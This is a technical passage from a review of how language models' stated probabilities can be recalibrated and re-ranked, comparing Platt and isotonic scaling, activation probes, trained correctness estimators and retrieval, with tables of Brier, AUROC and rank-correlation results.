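Among studies of frontier models from 2026, Igoe and colleagues most clearly separate the scale of a model's probabilities from their order. A typical hypothesis in their biology benchmark is that a drug lowers the activity of a gene in one type of cancer cell. The model sees up to 16 results from related experiments. The test set has 2,000 hypotheses from each of three fields, and half of them are true.

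The researchers fitted Platt scaling separately for each model and field. They also trained several models on the benchmark, including the classifier Ibis0, shown in the last row.

| Model | Brier, raw | Brier, Platt | AUROC, raw | AUROC, Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, immediate answer | 0.334 | 0.232 | 0.661 | 0.658 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.215 | 0.704 | 0.703 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.288 | 0.206 | 0.737 | 0.736 |
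| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.751 |
| Ibis0 classifier | 0.177 | 0.171 | 0.820 | 0.819 |

The four untrained models all had raw Brier scores worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 0.5. Platt scaling brought all four below 0.25 but hardly changed the ranking. The small changes in AUROC arose because the researchers recalibrated each half of the data with a map fitted on the other half.

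Before recalibration, Claude Opus 5 trailed the classifier by 0.100 in Brier score. Afterwards it trailed by 0.029, so about 70% of the gap came from the scale of its probabilities. Recalibration did not change the classifier's lead in AUROC.

A further experiment suggests that the better ranking depends on knowledge of the field. Igoe and colleagues trained the classifier on two fields at a time, tested it on the third, and compared its improvement over untrained Qwen3 with that of a classifier trained on all three. The classifier trained on two fields kept between 58% and 86% of the improvement in calibration. It kept much less of the improvement in resolution, which measures how well the forecasts separate true hypotheses from false ones. It kept 10% in one field and almost none in another, and in the remaining field its resolution was lower than that of untrained Qwen3.

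Calibration may have carried over to new fields partly because every field had the same share of true hypotheses, as the researchers acknowledge. A field where 10% of hypotheses are true would be a harder test. The equal shares do not explain the loss of resolution.

The classifier's better ranking sometimes came from predicting outcomes without evidence rather than from learning to weigh it. On genetic associations, it gave the right outcome an average probability of 0.73 before seeing any experimental results, and the results added only 0.05. Igoe and colleagues attribute the high starting probability to genetic variants that people tend to inherit together, which made some hypotheses predictable from others in the dataset. On the genes that cancer cells need to survive, the classifier started near 0.5, and the evidence added 0.18. Both cases involve knowledge, but only the ability to weigh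 evidence would help with hypotheses unlike those in training.

### Other causes of consistent error

A model that gives the same wrong order every time may lack the relevant facts or may have misread the question. In their repeat test, Woodrow and Piech ask how many people would respond to one word with another. A model that instead rates how closely the two words are related will give stable answers but still rank the pairs wrongly.

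PromptNCE's own results show that the wording of the base-rate prompt affects the estimates. A short version asks only how often a word is the first response. The fuller version adds examples and the usual range of the probabilities, but no frequency for the word in question. On Words, the fuller prompt raised ρ between the estimated and true base rates from 0.63 to 0.81 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.63 to 0.73 for Claude. Some of the error under the short prompt therefore had a cause other than the models' ignorance of how common the word is.

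The conditional probabilities also depend on the prompt. When Claude divided its probability among a list of candidates instead of judging one word alone, ρ on Words rose from 0.35 to 0.50. For GPT-5.2, the model used in the repeat test, ρ rose only from 0.33 to 0.38, so most of its consistent error remained.

A third possible cause is the way the model reports its confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes stated confidence as a lossy channel. If a model outputs 0.9 in many different internal states, the differences between those states can't be recovered from its reports. The reports then have a grouping loss even if the internal states contain the information needed to rank the items. Repeating the prompt would not reveal this, because a fixed reporting pattern produces the same 0.9 each time.

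The paper includes a test with GPT-4.1-nano on eight classification tasks, which combined several of the model's answers by vote. Accuracy was 73.1% with equal votes, 75.3% with votes weighted by a few verbal confidence levels, and 78.3% with votes weighted by numerical confidence scores. The finer scale produced more useful weights without giving the model new facts. However, the test used a small, older model, and a wider spread of scores helps only if it reflects real differences between items.

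Different changes to the prompt can help separate these causes:

| Cause | Two runs of the same prompt | Change that should improve the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Disagree | Averaging more runs |
| Misread question | Agree | Clearer wording or a fuller description of the task |
| Reporting habit | Agree | A finer scale or direct comparisons between items |
| Missing facts | Agree | Adding the facts to the prompt |

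The causes can occur together, and the tests do not separate them perfectly. For example, a fuller description of the task may also supply useful facts, and a model may fail to use facts that it receives. The strongest evidence for a knowledge gap is a ranking that stays the same when the wording and scale change but improves when the prompt includes the relevant facts.

By that standard, the case is good for the base rates on Words and weaker for the conditional probabilities. No one gave the model facts about individual word pairs, and the repeat test covered only 50 pairs, with one prompt and one model that newer ones have surpassed. A stronger test would run two or three repeats on several hundred pairs with current models. It would also tell the model what share of, say, 20 participants gave each response, and check whether the ranking improves by more than those 20 answers could achieve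 alone.

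## What can be done about the ranking errors that remain

Putting items in a better order requires information that the reported probabilities leave out. If the model contains this information, an analyst can look for it in other parts of the model, such as its internal activations. Otherwise, someone has to supply it as facts, measurements or graded examples.

### Reading a model's activations

A probe is a simple predictor trained on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. Yang and colleagues trained linear probes to predict how often a model answers a question correctly. They took the activations at the last token of the question, averaged them over the model's layers, and fitted one weight to each of the 2,880 or 4,096 averaged numbers. The model has not begun to answer at that point, so running the probe takes less computation than generating one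 token. Each cell of the table gives the ρ of stated confidence, then the ρ of the probe.

| Dataset | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.34 / 0.64 | 0.32 / 0.64 | 0.67 / 0.63 |
| SimpleQA | 0.10 / 0.16 | 0.02 / 0.03 | 0.33 / 0.16 |
| GSM8K | 0.13 / 0.46 | 0.06 / 0.41 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| MATH-500 | 0.15 / 0.65 | 0.20 / 0.71 | 0.36 / 0.54 |
| AIME | 0.40 / 0.59 | 0.13 / 0.57 | 0.72 / 0.49 |
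| MMLU | 0.17 / 0.56 | 0.31 / 0.47 | 0.51 / 0.28 |
| GPQA | 0.16 / 0.40 | 0.08 / −0.01 | 0.58 / 0.21 |

On TriviaQA, Olmo's activations contain a good deal of information, missing from its reports, about which questions it will get right. On SimpleQA they add little, partly because Olmo gets only 1.9% of the answers right, so most questions must have success rates at or near zero. If just 10% of the questions had success rates above zero, a score that ranked the questions perfectly but had no ties would reach a ρ of only about 0.52. This ceiling doesn't fully explain the result, because gpt-oss-20b's stated confidence reaches a ρ of 0.33 on SimpleQA even though the model is right only 3.9% of the time.

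For gpt-oss-20b, stated confidence beats the probe on six of the seven datasets, probably because the model reasons at length before it gives a number, while the probe uses only activations from before any reasoning. A probe's performance is therefore not an upper limit on what a model can report about itself.

A weak probe does not prove that the information is missing from the model. On GPQA, the probe for Qwen3-8B had a ρ of about zero, but the probability the same model gave to "Yes" when asked whether it could answer correctly had a ρ of 0.33. The GPQA probe had only 348 training questions to fit 4,096 weights, compared with 7,473 questions for TriviaQA.

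The "Yes" probability is worth trying first when a service returns token probabilities, because it needs no training. It ranked questions better than stated confidence did on six of seven datasets for Qwen3-8B, but worse on all seven for gpt-oss-20b.

Training a probe takes many more labels than fitting an isotonic map. Yang and colleagues graded 100 attempts at every training question, but found that 10 were enough. On TriviaQA, the Brier score of Olmo's probe was 0.110 with 100 attempts per question and 0.112 with 10. Even 10 attempts at each of 7,473 questions means grading about 75,000 answers, which is practical only if a program can grade them.

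### Moving a probe to another subject

Probes can fail badly outside the subject they were trained on. When Yang and colleagues trained Olmo's probe on GSM8K's school mathematics problems and tested it on SimpleQA's factual questions, its Brier score was 0.604. Random numbers between 0 and 1 would have scored about 0.313. A probe trained on TriviaQA, which also consists of factual questions, scored 0.040 on SimpleQA, and one trained on SimpleQA itself scored 0.013.

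Much of this failure probably comes from the scale of the probe's probabilities. Olmo answers 93% of GSM8K questions correctly but only 2% of SimpleQA questions, and assigning a probability of 0.79 to every SimpleQA question would score about as badly as the transferred probe. A recalibration map fitted on some SimpleQA questions could correct the scale. Yang and colleagues don't report ρ for transferred probes, so it is unclear how much of the ranking is preserved after transfer.

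Mixing subjects in the training data only partly helps. A probe trained on TriviaQA and GSM8K together did well on both, but its results on MMLU's general exam questions were inconsistent. For gpt-oss-20b, its Brier score on MMLU was 0.082, better than the 0.107 and 0.133 of the two single-subject probes. For Olmo, its score was 0.130, worse than the single-subject probes' 0.121 and 0.114.

### Training a separate estimator

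Probes require access to a model's activations, which commercial services do not provide. Pinocchio, the estimator by Hayes and colleagues, uses the question and the answer instead. It is an 8-billion-parameter language model trained on 32,419 graded responses from seven models. Its AUROC on the test set was 0.863, compared with 0.644 for stated confidence after isotonic regression.

Pinocchio ranks answers by their content, not only by the difficulty of the question. To separate the two, Hayes and colleagues took 397 questions that some models got right and others got wrong, and compared only answers to the same question. Pinocchio tended to rank the right answers higher, with an AUROC of 0.726.

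Pinocchio's prompt also names the benchmark and the model that answered. Without these labels, the AUROC on the test set fell to 0.813, so some of Pinocchio's advantage comes from the same kind of group information that separate isotonic maps use. The overall AUROC of 0.863 also mixes 20 benchmarks of very different difficulty. Within single benchmarks, the AUROC averaged 0.793 and ranged from 0.56 to 0.96, so a user with only one type of question should expect a result in that range.

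A much smaller version, with 0.8 billion parameters, performed about as well. The amount of training data mattered more. Training on 2,000 examples gave 91% of the full performance, and 5,000 gave 96%. Including weaker models in the training data also helped. On eleven models not in the training data, the average AUROC was 0.649 when only the four strongest models supplied training responses, and 0.814 when three weaker ones were added. The full version also reached an AUROC of 0.804 on GPT-6 Astra, which came out after the training.

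### When the subject is new

In one of two tests on unfamiliar material, Hayes and colleagues left five benchmarks at a time out of the training data. The AUROC averaged 0.875 on those benchmarks, almost the same as the 0.877 on the rest. But related benchmarks usually stayed in the training data. When the olympiad problems of OmniMath were left out, for instance, three other mathematics benchmarks remained.

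The harder test left out whole subject areas. Recalibrating with about 100 labels from the new area corrected most of the error of scale but did not correct the ranking. Hayes and colleagues report that the AUROC was lower than for unfamiliar models and that recalibration did not restore it, but they give no figure. Adding the answering model's stated confidence lowered the isotonic ECE from 0.080 to 0.065, still above the 0.050 of plain Platt scaling.

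This pattern is expected if the estimator has learned what mistakes look like in particular subjects. A hundred labels are enough to detect that its scores in a new subject are 20 points too high, but far too few for it to learn what wrong answers there look like. The classifier that Igoe and colleagues trained on biological hypotheses showed the same pattern in new fields.

More training can restore the ranking. Hayes and colleagues also used Pinocchio to judge whether generated images matched their descriptions, a task it had not been trained for. Its AUROC was 0.736 at first. After further training on images from four generators, it reached 0.953 on images from a fifth. They therefore advise recalibrating when only the probabilities have shifted, and fine-tuning when the ranking has also worsened.

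Someone who can train the answering model can also improve its stated confidence directly. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Confidence Dichotomy* for small models that search for information before answering. Their best-performing scheme gives a right answer a reward of at least 1, which rises with the stated confidence, and a wrong answer a reward of at most 0, which falls with the square of the confidence. This raised AUROC by up to 17%, equivalent to going from 0.70 to 0.82.

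### Looking facts up

If the model lacks facts, the obvious remedy is to add them to the prompt before asking for a probability. This suits questions about the world, such as how common a word is, because the true answer doesn't depend on what the model reads. It is less simple when the model reports confidence in its own answers, because looking things up changes which answers are right, so an isotonic map fitted on answers given from memory no longer applies.

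Search can also make a model more confident in its mistakes. Xuan and colleagues compared a 3-billion-parameter model answering from memory with a version trained to search. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, accuracy rose from 15.5% to 43.1%. But on the questions that every version got wrong, average confidence rose from 0.879 to 0.948.

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025), whose current version reports tests from August 2026, found a similar effect in larger models. With web search, GPT-5's accuracy on 783 factual questions rose from 75.5% to 90.7%, while its ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.17. Kale blames overconfidence, but overconfidence alone cannot produce an ECE of 0.17 when 90.7% of answers are right, because average confidence can then exceed accuracy by at most 0.093. The 75.5% figure also conflicts with a breakdown of the same test, which lists 418 questions that GPT-5 got wrong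 without search and so implies an accuracy below 47%. These problems make the study weak evidence about the size of the effect.

When a model searches before answering, the search results affect how well its confidence ranks its answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave two small models a passage containing the right answer, then added two more passages. Contradictory passages lowered the AUROC of stated confidence by 9% for one model and 16% for the other. Completely irrelevant passages lowered it almost as much, by the same percentages after rounding.

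The type of question matters too. In *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026), a model retrieved information and then estimated the probability that its answer was right. The AUROC was 0.72 and 0.77 on two versions of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several pages. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a similar dataset, it was 0.49 and 0.58. The paper attributes the low figures to wrong answers that already seemed plausible to the model, which none of the tested output-based scores could detect. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (2025) compared uncertainty scores with and without retrieval. Even after a correction designed for retrieval, some had a lower AUROC with retrieval than without it.

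An analyst should therefore remove irrelevant passages, ask for the probability again after the search, and check the new ranking on labelled items.

When searches need to be limited, the model's confidence can sometimes help identify which questions need one. In *Know Before You Fetch* (2026), confidence predicted which questions would benefit from reading one passage instead of none, with an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.74. It was close to useless for predicting which would benefit from reading five instead of one. The search engine's similarity scores predicted that better on two sets of questions, with AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.61.

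However, confidence is a poor guide to when a model should use retrieval on the topics it knows least about. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) found that a confidence score based on the model's margin between answers ranked the difficult medical questions in MedXpertQA no better than chance. Retrieval helped most on those questions, raising accuracy from 14.8% to 26.0%. For such material, it is safer to use retrieval on every question than to choose questions by confidence.

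### Counting instead of asking

Some probabilities can be measured instead of asking the model for them. Base rates are the clearest example, and true base rates greatly improved the PMI rankings in Woodrow and Piech's tests. Rarer labels need more data. If an emotion applies to 5% of comments, a sample of 500 will contain about 25 examples, giving an estimate with a relative standard error of about 20%. This is small compared with the differences between emotion labels in GoEmotions, whose log base rates have a standard deviation of 0.88. But if a word makes up one response in 10,000, it takes 100,000 responses to expect even ten examples.

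A model's success rate can also be measured if a program can check its answers. Yang and colleagues tested how well the result of one graded attempt, coded as 0 or 1, predicts a model's success rate on each problem. For Olmo on MATH-500, the mean squared error was 0.035, slightly lower than the probe's 0.037. Averaging ten attempts would cut the error to about 0.0035. Measuring the rate this way helps in deciding which problems to attempt more times, but it doesn't help with answers that nobody can check.

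### Adding other variables

Response length, the question's topic and other recorded features can improve a ranking if they carry information that the score lacks. Hayes and colleagues combined stated confidence with response length in a regression. The AUROC rose from 0.645 to 0.693 for GPT-5-mini. The AUROC over all three models was 0.649, barely above the 0.644 from isotonic regression without length.

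A variable that predicts mistakes well by itself may still add almost nothing to an existing score. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) added stated confidence to a score based on the geometry of a model's reasoning. For Gemini on medical questions, stated confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.751, but adding it raised the score's AUROC by only 0.002. For Claude on MMLU-Pro, a set of general exam questions, the gain was 0.112. The useful test is therefore to compare the rankings with and without the new variable on labelled items not used for fitting.

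### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | What it requires | What it can repair | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" probability | Token probabilities | Differences that the stated number hides | Worse than stated confidence for some models |
| Counting | Labelled data or checkable answers | Wrong base rates and success rates | Rare labels need very large samples |
| Looking facts up | A reliable source | Missing facts | Bad passages can worsen the ranking |
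| Extra variables | Recorded features and some labels | Errors that vary with the feature | May repeat what the score already contains |
| Probe | Activations and, usually, thousands of graded questions | Unreported information | Can fail on other subjects |
| Trained estimator | Thousands of graded responses, or a released model | Recognisable patterns of mistakes | Ranks less well in new subjects |

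The repeat-prompt test comes before any of these. If the runs disagree, averaging them may be enough. If they agree and the order is still wrong, it makes sense to begin with whatever costs least:

1. Reword the question, and compare the stated number with the "Yes" probability if it is available.
2. Count any probability that can be counted, and look up missing facts.
3. Add variables that are already on record, such as topic or response length.
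4. Test a released estimator on labelled items. If its ranking is poor, fine-tune it, or train a probe if the activations are accessible.
5. Fit isotonic regression to the improved score.

After each change, the analyst should measure ρ or AUROC on labelled items, and fit the isotonic map as soon as the ranking is good enough for the task. The map comes last because any change to the score makes an earlier map obsolete. PMI and other combined scores are an exception, because the analyst should apply the maps to the separate probabilities just before combining them.

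The isotonic step also needs labels that were not used to train the probe or estimator. An analyst with 3,000 graded answers might use 2,500 for training, 200 to fit the isotonic map and 300 for the final test.

A score that ranks well may still need isotonic recalibration. In the comparison by Hayes and colleagues, Pinocchio had an ECE of 0.107, much worse than the 0.009 of stated confidence after isotonic recalibration. But Pinocchio's Brier score was much better, at 0.164 against 0.231, because it separated right answers from wrong ones much more clearly.
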